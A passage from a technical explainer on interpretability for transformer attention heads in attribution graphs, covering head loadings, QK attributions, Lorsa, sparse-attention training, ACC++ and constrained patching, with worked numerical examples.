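$$L^h_{i\to j} = a_i\, a_j\, \big(v_j^\top W_{OV}^h\, v_i\big)\, \alpha^h_{q,p}.$$

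The attention part of the edge is the sum of the loadings of all the heads in the layer. The other parts come through the layer's MLP and, if the features are at the same token, through the residual stream. A head's output can also affect the target through the same layer's MLP, but the loading doesn't include this effect.

The formula is similar to the single-head edge between transcoder features, but it has a decoder vector at both ends. A transcoder's encoder produces the target's activation in the replacement model. Kamath and colleagues treat an autoencoder's encoder only as a way to measure how active each feature is, not as part of a replacement model, so they leave it out of the formula. The loading measures how far the head's output points in the target feature's direction.

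It also includes the target's activation, $a_j$, which a transcoder edge does not. This makes edges into strongly active targets larger, but it doesn't affect a comparison of heads within one edge, because all the heads share the same $a_i$ and $a_j$.

With $v_j$, the contributions to a target no longer add up to its pre-activation, because they measure the residual stream along the target's direction, and other active features overlap with that direction. In a transcoder graph, comparing the sum with the pre-activation can reveal programming mistakes, but that check is not available in the same form here.

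To see why attention weights alone aren't enough to identify the carriers, suppose $a_i = 4$, $a_j = 3$, and two heads connect the features:

| Head | Attention weight | $v_j^\top W_{OV}^h v_i$ | Head loading |
|---|---|---|---|
| $h$ | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.92 |
| $g$ | 0.1 | 1.5 | 1.80 |

Head $h$ attends to the source token eight times as strongly as $g$ does, but the two carry nearly the same amount of the edge, because $g$ maps this source feature to this target feature much more strongly per unit of attention.

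In the "Aunt Sally" prompt, a small set of heads carried the edges from the "Sally" features to the "Sally" logit and to features that promote the word. The graph also had many edges from the first "Aunt" to the first "Sally". Most connected an "Aunt" feature to a feature for "the last token was Aunt", and the same few heads carried nearly all the strong ones. These many edges mostly reflected a single operation, copying a token's identity to the next position.

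On a French prompt asking for the opposite of "petit" (small), Ameisen, Lindsey and their colleagues saw edges from features for "small" to features for "large", and suspected that special heads reversed the meaning. Kamath and colleagues later used the loadings to show that a limited group of heads carried these edges.

"Small" is relative to the size of the model. To test the "Aunt Sally" mechanism, Kamath and colleagues had to intervene on roughly 3–10% of all heads, perhaps because later heads compensate when earlier ones stop attending.

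### Yellow and red bananas

The clearest case where the heads matter more than the features is a yes-or-no question. Kamath and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Answer with yes or no. The color of a banana is yellow?" and it answered "Yes". When they replaced "yellow" with "red", it answered "No". They expected the model to work out a banana's colour first and then compare it with the colour in the question, but found no clear evidence of this.

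In the yellow graph, "Yes" traced back to features for correct answers, and these traced back to a feature for plausible properties of things. In the red graph, "No" traced back to features for false statements about equalities, and these traced back to a feature for discordant statements. The "plausible" feature was active only on the yellow prompt and the "discordant" feature only on the red one, so by this point the model had already distinguished the true statement from the false one.

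One step further back, the two graphs looked much the same. The "plausible" and "discordant" features both received strong inputs from features on the token "banana". Some were banana features, and others were generic noun features, such as features for nouns after descriptors. The exact set varied a little between the prompts, but the differences didn't explain why it would activate "plausible" in one and "discordant" in the other.

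One set of attention heads, which Kamath and colleagues call concordance heads, carried the edges on the yellow prompt, and a different set, the discordance heads, carried them on the red prompt.

Similar sources can reach different targets because each head has its own OV matrix. The concordance heads turn features of the banana token into the "plausible" feature, and the discordance heads turn them into the "discordant" one. Both sets of heads are available on both prompts, so which set has more effect depends on the attention weights. Kamath and colleagues split the attention scores into contributions from pairs of features and found that yellow paired with banana raised the scores of the concordance heads and lowered those of the discordance heads. Red paired with banana did the opposite.

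The comparison between the colour and the fruit therefore happens in the attention scores, and its result determines which heads carry the edge. An edge summed over heads would show that banana features activate "plausible" on one prompt and "discordant" on the other, but not why.

Kamath and colleagues tested this account by steering, which means raising or lowering a feature during the run. On the yellow prompt, they raised one "red" feature and lowered one "yellow" feature, but only in the query-side input to the concordance and discordance heads. The concordance heads then attended less from "yellow" to "banana", and the discordance heads attended more. The answer changed from "Yes" to "No", even at moderate steering strengths.

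In further experiments, scaling the output of a single concordance or discordance head was enough to change the answer, and scaling several together had a stronger effect. Turning "No" into "Yes" with the concordance heads took stronger steering than turning "Yes" into "No" with the discordance heads. Kamath and colleagues suggest that several concordance heads might each check a different aspect of a statement, all of which have to be right, while one discordance head might be enough to signal an error. These experiments don't test that explanation directly.

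The same heads seem to work on arithmetic. The model answered "Yes" to "18+5=23?" and "No" when the 5 was changed to a 6. Concordance heads attended more from "23" to the second number when the sum was correct, and discordance heads did so when it was wrong. Again, there was no clear sign that the model computed the right answer first.

The steering experiments are much better evidence than the loadings alone, because they modified the real model and its answer changed as predicted. But they cover only a few simple prompts. Kamath and colleagues call their conclusion preliminary, and they don't yet know exactly what information the OV circuits turn into the "plausible" and "discordant" signals.

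### When a head isn't the right unit

Kamath and colleagues name a head, such as a "concordance head", only for what it does on the prompt in question, and generally don't expect it to have just that role on other text. Some jobs are also spread over several heads. Interpretability researchers call this attention superposition, by analogy with features that share neurons.

Jermyn and colleagues tested for it by training multi-token transcoders in which each feature could use only one head. These usually needed two to four times as many active features as the normal version to reach the same reconstruction error, and their features more often attended between tokens that seemed unrelated.

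They also found signs that operations are spread across layers. To reach the same error, an autoencoder trained on the value vectors of layers 4 and 10 together needed about half as many active features as two autoencoders trained on the layers separately. If a single operation is split between layers 4 and 10, a graph with one attention layer per edge will show it as two unrelated steps. The loadings would be accurate, but a list of heads would be a poor description of what the model is doing.

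A more radical response is to replace the heads. Jermyn and colleagues first tried an attention replacement layer with many more heads than the original, trained to give the same output with a penalty that favoured simple heads. Some of the new heads performed induction. Others implemented skip-trigrams, in which a particular earlier token and the current token together promote a particular next token. But the results were always somewhat messy, and the layer was hard to scale and to train well. They turned to simpler experiments, though they still think the approach could probably work.

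He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, got further with a similar idea. Their replacement, Lorsa (low-rank sparse attention), has thousands of heads per layer, and each head reads one direction from the stream and writes one direction to it. Its OV matrix is the product of a column and a row, $W_{OV}^h = w_O^h (w_V^h)^\top$, so the virtual weight of an edge between two transcoder features splits into two ordinary dot products:

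$$e_j^\top W_{OV}^h\, d_i = \big(e_j^\top w_O^h\big)\big((w_V^h)^\top d_i\big).$$

The second factor is how strongly the head reads the source feature, and the first is how strongly its output activates the target. A Lorsa head can therefore be a node in the graph, with one edge coming in and another going out. Its activation at position $q$ is

$$z^h_q = \sum_{p \le q} \alpha^h_{q,p}\, (w_V^h)^\top x_p,$$

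and the separate terms of this sum show which earlier tokens it came from. At each token, only the heads with the largest activations contribute to the output.

He and colleagues trained Lorsa on two models:

| Model | Original heads per layer | Lorsa heads per layer | Active Lorsa heads per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 12 | about 6,000 | 64 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | about 32,000 | 128 |

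About a quarter of the learned units were spread over more than one original head. For example, a Lorsa head in Pythia-160M that performs induction only for the word "you" corresponds almost equally to two of the model's heads. A list of head loadings would include both heads but wouldn't show that they were doing one thing together.

In the Llama model, for example, three Lorsa heads bring information about the first number to the last token on the prompt "36+62=". One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and the third to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8, so only 36 fits all three. Three more heads do the same for 62.

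He and colleagues also used a language model to score how well short explanations fitted Lorsa heads and autoencoder features in Pythia-160M. Across layers, Lorsa heads scored better in 6 of 24 comparisons, worse in 3, and about the same in the other 15. This suggests that Lorsa heads are roughly as interpretable as autoencoder features.

Lorsa heads are simple only on the OV side, though. Reconstruction became much worse when He and colleagues reduced the dimension of the queries and keys, so they kept the original dimension and had groups of 64 or 128 heads share one QK circuit. Heads in the same group have the same attention pattern but sometimes no obvious connection in meaning. Most Lorsa heads also ended up inactive, which wastes much of the computation. Lorsa's reconstruction errors tend to occur on the same tokens, and point in similar directions, as those of an autoencoder trained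 on the same layer, so there may be something in attention outputs that both methods miss.

OpenMOSS, the Fudan University group behind Lorsa, has since combined it with transcoders in what it calls complete replacement models. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026), in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, announced that Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features, can generate graphs from these models for Qwen3-1.7B. Transcoder features appear as circles and Lorsa heads as triangles. Selecting a triangle shows which tokens the head took information from, and which pairs of features made it attend there. The graph thus shows a step with its own description where there would otherwise have been an unexplained edge between two features.

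Replacing both attention and MLPs also introduces errors from both replacements. Neither that announcement nor Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* reports how large these errors are. Their size matters because Kamath and colleagues decided against their own substitutes for attention layers due to accumulating errors.

### Training the model to use fewer connections

Draye and colleagues change the model itself, so that few heads are left to carry any one edge. They continue training an existing model with a gate on every connection between two tokens in every head. A gate is either open or closed, and the probability that it is open depends on the query and the key:

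$$\tilde\alpha^h_{q,p} = g^h_{q,p}\,\alpha^h_{q,p}, \qquad P(g^h_{q,p} = 1) = \sigma(\text{query}_q \cdot \text{key}_p),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Closed gates make it possible for an attention weight to be exactly zero, which a softmax alone doesn't allow. The remaining weights are not scaled up again, so they can add up to less than one. For an attribution graph this changes little, because the recorded gates are constants like the attention weights.

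Training minimises the expected number of open gates while holding the model's prediction loss at a chosen target. If the loss is below the target, the pressure to close gates increases, and if it is above, the pressure eases. Draye and colleagues applied this to GPT-2 with 124 million parameters and to OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion:

| Model | Original loss | Target loss | Connections still active |
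|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 3.48 | 3.50 | 0.22% |
| OLMo-7B | 2.25 | 2.29 | 0.44% |

Both models finished within 0.01 of the target loss. At these losses, the sparse models assign the correct next token about 2% and 4% less probability, on geometric average, than the originals. OLMo's benchmark results also stayed close to the original's. On a 64-token text, a head in the sparse GPT-2 has fewer than ten active connections on average. Training on a single H100 took 7 days for GPT-2 and 14 for OLMo.

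They then trained cross-layer transcoders for the original and the sparse GPT-2, and measured how many heads carried each edge. Transcoders for OLMo would have taken too much compute. On the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", the features for "large" have direct edges to the logit for "small". In the sparse model, five heads accounted for 80% of the total attribution of these edges, compared with more than forty in the original. The five heads read from "large" and write straight to the last token, so no path runs through two of them and no path is counted twice.

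The difference between five and forty is unusually large. Averaged over the edges of ten graphs, the sparse model needed 3.4 times fewer heads and 16.1 times fewer individual connections between tokens to reach 90% of the attribution. Computing each graph also took minutes instead of hours, because a closed connection has a share of exactly zero and can be skipped.

The transcoders' errors remain, since sparse attention doesn't address the MLPs. The bigger difficulty is that the sparse model works differently from the original. Draye and colleagues ranked the heads of both GPT-2 models by importance on two standard tasks, and only 40–50% of the top heads were the same. Matching heads shared about 5–10% of their strongest connections, compared with 2–5% for heads paired at random. They don't regard this as a failure, because they want a model that is easier to understand, not a faithful copy.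 But the five heads found in the sparse model may not be the ones that carried the same edge in the original GPT-2.

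## What does an edge claim, and what does it leave out?

Suppose a graph has an edge of 6 from feature $i$ to feature $j$. The edge means that feature $i$ supplied 6 units of $j$'s pre-activation on this prompt, given the attention weights and normalisation denominators that the model had on this prompt. Under those conditions the number is exact. But it is easy to read more into it, and none of the following is true in general:

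- Removing feature $i$ from the original model would lower $j$'s pre-activation by 6.
- Feature $i$ made a head attend to its token.
- Feature $i$ affects $j$ on other prompts too.
- A feature with no edge to $j$ had no effect on $j$.

The effect of removing a feature can differ from its edge because the original model then recomputes its attention patterns. The edge can also vanish on another prompt, since the attention weight may be close to zero even though the virtual weight is the same. Ameisen and colleagues explain that the graph shows what information moves between tokens but not why the model moved it. Mazur and colleagues accept the same limit for image models and call tracing the attention weights to their causes a separate, harder problem.

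A graph contains only active features by default, so inactive features have no nodes or edges, though their inactivity sometimes matters. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for familiar people and things suppress a group of "can't answer" features. When a question is about Michael Jordan, the "can't answer" features are inactive and the graph omits them, although the model might have declined to answer if they had been active. Ameisen and colleagues found these features by comparing prompts about familiar names with prompts about invented ones, such as "Michael Batkin".

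Shi and colleagues rank claims about features by strength, from the claim that a feature is present in the network to the claim that it explains a computation. Claims near the top of their scale require intervening on the feature and measuring a change in the model's behaviour. An edge is computed from a single unmodified run, so by itself it can't support a claim that strong about the original model.

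### The derivative that freezing removes

The product rule gives the omitted part exactly. For a single head, with the index $h$ dropped, the output is $o_q = \sum_{p \le q} \alpha_{q,p} W_{OV}\, x_p$. A change in $x_p$ alters the vector that the head copies, and it also alters the attention weights. For a source position $p$ before $q$,

$$\frac{\partial o_q}{\partial x_p} = \underbrace{\alpha_{q,p}\, W_{OV}}_{\text{kept}} \; + \; \underbrace{\sum_{p' \le q} W_{OV}\, x_{p'} \left(\frac{\partial \alpha_{q,p'}}{\partial x_p}\right)^{\!\top}}_{\text{omitted}}.$$

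Of all the attention scores at destination $q$, the vector $x_p$ enters only $s_{q,p}$. The softmax then spreads a change in that score over all the weights:

$$\frac{\partial \alpha_{q,p'}}{\partial s_{q,p}} = \alpha_{q,p'}\big(\mathbf{1}(p' = p) - \alpha_{q,p}\big).$$

Substituting this into the omitted sum reduces it to a single term:

$$\alpha_{q,p}\,\big(W_{OV}\, x_p - o_q\big)\left(\frac{\partial s_{q,p}}{\partial x_p}\right)^{\!\top}.$$

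The last factor is how much the score for position $p$ changes when $x_p$ changes. The bracket is what the head would write if it attended only to $p$, minus what it actually writes. Raising the score for $p$ moves the head's output towards $W_{OV}\, x_p$, so it has no effect if the output already equals $W_{OV}\, x_p$.

This is the key-side term, because $x_p$ acts through the key. The vector at the destination acts through the query, which enters every score at once, so its term is a sum over positions:

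$$\sum_{p \le q} \alpha_{q,p}\,\big(W_{OV}\, x_p - o_q\big)\left(\frac{\partial s_{q,p}}{\partial x_q}\right)^{\!\top},$$

where the derivative holds the keys constant. The destination token also attends to itself, so $x_q$ has a key-side term as well.

To get the effect on a target feature, multiply by its encoder vector. Let $c_p = e_j^\top W_{OV}\, x_p$ be what position $p$ would contribute to the target if it received all of the head's attention, and let $\bar c = \sum_p \alpha_{q,p}\, c_p$ be what the head actually contributes. The key-side effect of feature $i$, per unit of its activation, is then

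$$\alpha_{q,p}\,(c_p - \bar c)\left(\frac{\partial s_{q,p}}{\partial x_p}\right)^{\!\top} d_i.$$

*Architecture Before the Formula* (2026) divides the training gradients through a head in the same way, into one part for the values and another for the routing. It also notes that the derivatives with respect to the scores sum to zero over the source positions. They must, because adding the same number to every score leaves the softmax unchanged.

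### A feature with no edge that matters

The earlier single-layer, two-position attention example can show how much this leaves out. Feature $i$ at position 1 had an edge of 6 to the target, feature $k$ at position 2 had an edge of 2.25, and the pre-activation was 8.25. The head attended from position 2 to position 1 with a weight of 0.75. This weight was an assumption, but a softmax over two positions gives 0.75 and 0.25 when the scores differ by $\ln 3$, or about 1.10.

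We now add a third coordinate to the residual stream. The key matrix reads it, but the OV matrix and the target's encoder vector do not. A feature $u$ at position 1 writes only to this coordinate and accounts for 1.0 of position 1's 1.10 lead in attention score. None of the earlier numbers change. The edge from $u$ to the target is zero because the head copies nothing that $u$ writes.

Removing $u$ from the real head reduces the lead to 0.10, so the weight on position 1 falls from 0.75 to about 0.525. Position 1 contributes 8 to the target per unit of attention, and position 2 contributes 1. With the 2 units that reach the target directly from feature $k$, the new pre-activation is

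$$2 + 0.525 \times 8 + 0.475 \times 1 \approx 6.67.$$

Removing $u$, a feature with no edge, therefore caused a drop of 1.58. The usual check on the graph would not reveal the problem, since the edges already add up to 8.25 without any contribution from $u$. Removing $u$ also changes the other edges. The edge from $i$ falls from 6 to 4.20, so part of its original value depended on $u$.

The omitted derivative gives a drop of $0.75 \times (8 - 6.25) \times 1.0 = 1.31$, where 6.25 is the head's total contribution to the target. This underestimates the real drop because a derivative describes small changes, and lowering a score by 1.0 is not small.

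### When the omitted terms are small

With two positions, the key-side term simplifies to $\alpha_{q,1}\,\alpha_{q,2}\,(c_1 - c_2)$ times the change in the score. It is largest when the head splits its attention evenly between positions that would contribute very different amounts. It is close to zero when the head attends almost entirely to one position or both positions would contribute the same amount.

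For a feature like $u$, the omitted terms are the whole effect. This can easily happen in a real head, because the key and value matrices each read a small part of the stream, and not necessarily the same part. Features at the destination can also have most of their influence through the query. They may determine where the head attends without supplying any of the content it retrieves.

A small derivative doesn't guarantee a small effect, though. Suppose the head in the example attended to position 1 with a weight of 0.99, and $u$ supplied 5 units of the score. Based on the derivative, removing $u$ would lower the pre-activation by 0.35. But the weight would actually fall to 0.40 and the pre-activation would drop by 4.13, about twelve times the estimate.

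AtP* (2024) reports this problem in attribution patching, a method that uses gradients to estimate the effect of replacing one component's activation. Saturated attention made the method miss many important components, especially queries and keys. The remedy is to recompute the softmax with the new query or key, take the actual change in the attention weights, and use the gradient only for the rest of the model. Correcting all the queries and keys this way takes less compute than two forward passes.

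The other case, where the attended positions contribute alike, can be just as misleading. Suppose a head divides its attention between two copies of a name. Lowering the score of one copy moves attention to the other, so the target's input barely changes. Lowering both would move attention to tokens without the name, which could change that input a lot. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) calls this compensation between positions attention self-repair, and proves that it makes the gradient with respect to a score nearly vanish even when the gradient with respect to the attention weight is large.

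So restoring the missing derivative to the graph would give $u$ an edge in the two-position example, but the graph would still omit features that keep a head's attention saturated.

### What three real graphs leave out

How much the omission matters depends on the prompt. For the acronym prompt, "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", we can learn a lot from the edges in the graph, which show the heads moving first-letter information to the end of the prompt. Other features that are active because the model is in the middle of writing an acronym also have positive edges to the output.

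The word "National" has almost no influence in this graph, yet the model has to continue with the D of "Digital" rather than repeat the N that is already there. Ameisen and colleagues suggest that "National" acts mainly by changing attention patterns. This hypothesis is plausible, because matching the N with "National" would help the model find where to continue. But the lack of strong edges is equally compatible with "National" having no important role, so we can't tell from the graph which explanation is right.

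The graph for the "Aunt Sally" prompt is much less informative. It shows that the model copied the name, but not why it copied that word rather than another word in the prompt, such as "visiting" or "sad". Researchers had already used older methods to explain this in simpler models. An early head copies the identity of each token to the one after it, so "Sally" carries a record that "Aunt" came before it. When "Aunt" appears again, a later head attends to the token with the matching record. Ameisen and colleagues concede that their graph might count as a step backwards here, because it leaves out this known mechanism.

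The missing part is harder to guess for a multiple-choice question. In one prompt, the question is what year World War II ended, and the choices are (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "B". The graph traces this answer to the token "B" and to a feature that is active on tokens following "(b)". It leaves out the step that identified 1945 as the correct year.

Ameisen and colleagues investigated this case by hand. They found three features that seem to be active on the correct option in multiple-choice questions, and their interventions indicated that these features were crucial. They guessed that the last token attends to the option marked as correct and copies its letter, but they could not rule out other routes. For example, the model might attach a shared label to "B" and "1945", which would let the last token attend directly to the letter.

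### Splitting an attention score into pairs of features

Kamath and colleagues set out to fill these gaps with QK attributions. The method relies on the attention score before the softmax being bilinear, which means that it is linear in the query-side vector when the key-side vector is fixed, and the other way round. With $W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K$,

$$s_{q,p} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_h}}\; x_q^\top W_{QK}\, x_p.$$

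Both stream vectors are sums of feature directions, plus a bias and a reconstruction error. Multiplying out the two sums gives one term for every pair:

$$s_{q,p} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_h}} \Big( \sum_{k}\sum_{i} a_k\, a_i\; v_k^\top W_{QK}\, v_i \;+\; \text{terms with a bias or an error} \Big).$$

Here $k$ runs over the features active at the destination and $i$ over those active at the source. The vectors $v_k$ and $v_i$ are decoder vectors of the residual-stream autoencoders. The terms add up exactly to the score, and Kamath and colleagues list them by size. For models with rotary position encoding, the matrix between the two vectors also depends on the distance between the tokens.

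The natural unit is a pair of features, one at the destination and one at the source, because a match between query and key is a product. A feature for "Aunt" at the destination raises the score only if the source has something for it to match. The drawback is the number of terms, since a hundred active features at each of two tokens make 10,000 pairs for every head.

In a graph with head loadings, one can trace an edge to the heads that carried it, and then to the pairs of features that contributed to their attention scores. For the edges that carry "Sally" to the second "Aunt", Kamath and colleagues found that the heads favoured both names in general and names of aunts and uncles in particular.

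One experiment removed the "name of aunt or uncle" features on the "Sally" token from the keys that chosen heads use to compute attention. It left the values unchanged, so the heads could still copy "Sally" if they attended to it. The model stopped repeating the name and predicted generic names for aunts instead. The features had therefore affected the answer by changing where the heads attended, which an edge computed with attention held fixed can't show.

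When Kamath and colleagues also froze the attention patterns of all the other heads, they needed to change fewer than half as many heads for the same effect. This supports their suspicion that later heads compensate for earlier ones. It also means that the effect of an intervention depends on which other parts of the model can change in response.

They also examined the earlier step, in which information about "Aunt" moves to the first "Sally". The scores came mostly from query-side features for first names matching key-side features for titles before names, such as "Aunt" or "Mr." This analysis left out position, which must matter when a text contains several titles and names, since each name should attend to its own title.

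Several matches can raise the same score independently. When the aunt is called "Mary Sue" and the prompt ends in "Aunt Mary", features for "Mary" match a feature for the token after "Mary", and, separately, features for the names of aunts and uncles match each other. Mixed pairs, such as "Mary" with the name of an aunt, contribute little. Even on this single prompt, it would be wrong to say that the head responds to only one kind of match.

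QK attributions also helped with the French prompt that asks for the opposite of "petit". Reducing "opposite" features on the query side made the model output synonyms such as "peu" and "faible" instead of a word for "large". Reducing "adjective" features on the key side had a similar but weaker effect.

### Does a "correct answer" feature explain multiple choice?

For the question about World War II, the heads that carried the answer had high scores for tokens with "correct answer" features. Part of these scores came from the query bias, so these heads tend to attend to correct answers in any context. Features that indicate a multiple-choice question strengthened this tendency.

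Kamath and colleagues tested this by lowering the "correct answer" features on the tokens of option B, again only on the key side. In some runs they also added the features to option A or option C. They report that these experiments confirmed the mechanism.

The LessWrong post *correct answer features cannot explain multiple choice* argues that such features can't be the main mechanism in general. If the options come before the question, the model can't compute which one is right as it processes them, because earlier tokens can't attend to later ones. Some questions have the same problem even when the question comes first. If a question asks which of two hands wins at rock-paper-scissors, the first hand is neither right nor wrong until the second appears.

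The post tests three combinations of Llama 3 models and question types on which the model scored at least 90% in both orders, question first and options first. Llama 3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, got 98.6% on a set of easy science questions with the question first and 91.8% with the options first. Nearly the same heads contributed most to the right answer in both orders, and the top ones were ranked identically. The post concludes that the models probably use some other mechanism in both cases.

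The theoretical argument is sound, but it only shows that the feature can't handle every format. Kamath and colleagues studied another model on a prompt where the question came first, and they changed the features rather than just listing heads. The Llama result depends on assuming that the same heads imply the same mechanism. The author acknowledges that if different circuits fed the same heads, the test would not detect it.

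### Competition between positions

A QK attribution explains an attention score, but an edge depends on the attention weight. The weight on "Sally" also depends on the scores of all the other tokens, so it could be high because "Sally" has a high score or because something lowered the other tokens' scores. Some large terms in a QK attribution may not affect the attention pattern, such as a query-side feature that adds 3 to the score of every token.

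Kamath and colleagues can compute the attributions at every position, including negative ones, but they have no automatic way to pick out the important inhibitory effects, so they have to look for them by hand.

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, explain the weight itself. Their method, ACC++, needs no transcoders or autoencoders. It takes a head that attends strongly from one token to another and looks for a small set of contributions without which it would not have done so. On the query side, it works like this:

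1. Split the stream vector at the destination into the outputs of all earlier heads and MLPs, plus the embedding.
2. Apply a singular value decomposition to the head's QK matrix. This gives pairs of directions, one on the query side and one on the key side, that together produce the score.
3. Project each component's output onto each query-side direction. Every combination of component and direction is a candidate signal.
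4. Estimate how much each signal contributed to the attention weight, then remove the signals one by one from the largest down, recomputing the softmax each time, until the weight falls below a threshold.

The key side works similarly, but a signal is removed from all source tokens at once, so its effect on the competing positions also counts. In the main experiment, the threshold was 2.5 divided by the number of available tokens, so with 20 tokens the removals stop when the weight falls below 0.125.

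The estimate in step 4 uses integrated gradients, which average the derivative along a path from equal attention to the actual pattern. This reduces the problem of saturation. In the two-position example, removing $u$ lowers the weight on position 1 by 0.225. Integrating the gradients gives an estimate of 0.228, while the ordinary derivative gives 0.188.

To build a circuit, ACC++ starts from the components that directly affect the output, finds the signals behind their attention, and repeats this for the heads that sent those signals. Franco and colleagues tried it on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bottle to", which should continue with "Mary". The average circuit in Gemma-2 2B had 87 nodes and 215 edges, compared with 688 and 7,086 for an earlier version of the method that replaced the softmax with a linear approximation. Most signals used only one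 direction of the QK matrix. Removing selected signals tended to affect the model's performance much more than removing random ones.

The signals are harder to interpret than their small number suggests. A language model wrote a short description of each one, and a test then checked whether the description fitted the signal's strongest examples better than it fitted random text. Descriptions met this fairly low standard for 63% of signals in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and only 31% in Gemma-2 2B.

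One of their findings bears on the multiple-choice dispute. In GPT-2 small, the same late head copies the right name whichever order the names come in, but different signals determine where it attends. When the right name comes second, as in "Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four earlier heads mark "Kelly" as the second item in a pair, and the late head uses this mark to attend to her name. When the right name comes first, the mark would be on the wrong person, and the head's attention depends on more general cues about sentence structure. Because two prompts can use the same head for the same task through different signals, matching lists of heads in Llama are weak evidence of a matching mechanism.

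ACC++ can identify an MLP as the source of a signal, but it doesn't trace what caused the MLP to produce that signal, which transcoders handle well. Its edges describe what directed each head's attention, while the edges of an attribution graph describe what the heads copied. Draye and colleagues try to get both kinds of information from one graph. For a given pair of tokens in a head, they compute how every other feature in the graph affects the query and the key. This takes less compute in their sparse models, where most connections are closed.

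### Why hold the pattern fixed anyway?

Given these omissions, one might want a graph that includes both kinds of effect from the start. The trouble is that in the real head the effects don't add up. In the two-position example with feature $u$, the drops in the target's pre-activation are:

| Removed | Drop according to the edges | Drop in the real head |
|---|---|---|
| feature $i$ | 6 | 6 |
| feature $u$ | 0 | 1.58 |
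| both | 6 | 5.77 |

Removing both features has less effect than removing $i$ alone. Without $i$, position 1 has nothing useful to copy, so losing attention there does no harm, and position 2 gains a little. The separate drops sum to 7.58, which is more than the drop from removing both, so adding one fixed number per feature cannot predict all three results. Any graph that gave $u$ an edge would need a rule for dividing the credit between what the head copied and why it attended there.

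In the same example, even a nonzero edge can mispredict the effect of removing a feature. If $i$ itself had supplied the 1.0 that raised the score, removing $i$ would have lowered the pre-activation by 5.77, rather than the 6 given by its edge.

Freezing avoids the problem because we can first ask what the model does given its attention patterns, and then ask why it has those patterns. Ameisen and colleagues defend freezing on these grounds, following Elhage and colleagues. For the first question, the edges give a sum that is exact on the prompt. We can then use QK attributions and ACC++ to address the second question for the few heads that turn out to matter, which is far less work than explaining every attention pattern in the model.

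What a model computes from the information its heads move is often more interesting than why the heads attend where they do. When Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "calc: 36+59=", heads have to bring the two numbers to the equals sign, but finding them is easy because there are only two. The harder part is adding them. One group of features combines the final digits, 6 and 9, into a sum ending in 5. Others combine the numbers' rough sizes into a total of around 92. Together they give 95. A graph with frozen attention shows these steps, and explaining the attention patterns would probably add little.

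Ameisen and colleagues chose their case studies partly because attention was not central to them, and they found the graph "essentially useless" on many prompts. We therefore can't use the published cases to estimate how often frozen attention is good enough. The clearest failures are prompts where the model has to select one of several candidates already in the text, such as a name or an answer option.

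## Do interventions confirm the edges?

To test an edge, researchers change the source feature in the original model and measure how the target responds. They usually multiply the source's activation by some factor $M$. A factor of 0 removes the feature, and a factor of −1 reverses its contribution. If the attention weights and normalisation denominators keep their recorded values and no MLP reacts along the way, the target's pre-activation should change by

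$$\Delta_j = (M-1)\,E_{i\to j}.$$

In the earlier single-layer example, the edge from feature $i$ to the target was 6, and the target's pre-activation was 8.25. Removing $i$ should lower the pre-activation to 2.25. Multiplying $i$'s activation by −1 should lower the pre-activation by 12, to −3.75, which switches the target off.

Ameisen and colleagues often use a factor of −1 and plot the target's activation as a fraction of its original value. This shows whether the target responds, but not always how large the edge is. In the example, any edge above 4.125 would have switched the target off.

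### Constrained patching

A cross-layer feature writes to several layers, so it's not obvious how to change it. Adjusting each write during a forward pass can count the feature's effect twice. Suppose a feature writes one unit to the MLP output of layer 2 and one to that of layer 3, but in the original model the unit at layer 3 appears only because the MLP there responds to the unit at layer 2. Removing the unit at layer 2 then also removes the one at layer 3. If we subtract another unit at layer 3, the model loses three units instead of two.

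Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with a procedure they call constrained patching:

1. Run the model on the prompt and record its MLP outputs and attention patterns.
2. Choose a range of layers that starts where the source begins to write and stops at some end layer.
3. For each layer $\ell$ in the range, take the recorded MLP output $m^\ell$ at the source's position and change only the source's share of it: $\tilde m^\ell = m^\ell + (M-1)\,a_i\,d_i^\ell$.
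4. Run the model again with the MLP outputs in the range held at these values and the attention patterns held at the recorded ones. After the end layer, the MLPs respond normally.

Each write in the range now counts once, because no MLP there can respond to the change. But the result depends on the end layer, and no single range captures the source feature's whole effect. If the source is in layer 1 and the range ends at layer 5, the change will affect a feature in layer 3, but the fixed MLP outputs prevent that feature from passing much of the change on. If the range ends earlier, it leaves out more of the source's own writes.

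This dependence can help locate a mechanism. On the acronym prompt, the "Analytics" features promote "DAG" mostly through other features in layer 13 and beyond. Ameisen and colleagues therefore expected that changing an "Analytics" feature would have less effect as the range extended over those layers, because the features in between could no longer change in response.

They also describe iterative patching, a variant that recomputes the transcoder features inside the range so that these features can respond to the intervention. This includes more of the source's effect, but each round of decoding and encoding adds error. They prefer the constrained version for testing edges because it limits indirect effects.

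### Why a direct edge nearly always passes

If the range extends to the target's own layer, every MLP output between the source and the target is fixed, and so is every attention pattern. The change can then reach the target only through the residual stream and the heads' value and output matrices. The edge sums over exactly these paths, so the experiment repeats the same multiplication of vectors and matrices.

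Ameisen and colleagues consider a direct edge nearly certain to pass the test when attention is frozen, and guaranteed to pass if the intervention range ends at the target's layer. If the range ends earlier, the outputs of the MLPs between its last layer and the target can still change. Recomputing the normalisation denominators can also make the size of the response differ from the edge weight.

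A badly trained transcoder would pass this test too. Even if its vectors were meaningless, adding a decoder vector to the residual stream would still change the dot product with an encoder vector by the predicted amount. The test can reveal a programming mistake, but it can't show that the features are real units of the model's computation or that the model would respond this way if its attention pattern could change.

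Suppose a graph contains a chain in which feature A excites feature B, B excites feature C, and C promotes a word. Suppressing A lowers B almost automatically, so the informative part of the experiment is how C and the word respond. They will respond as the graph implies only if the original model's MLPs react to the change in B roughly as the transcoder features do.

### Tests of longer chains

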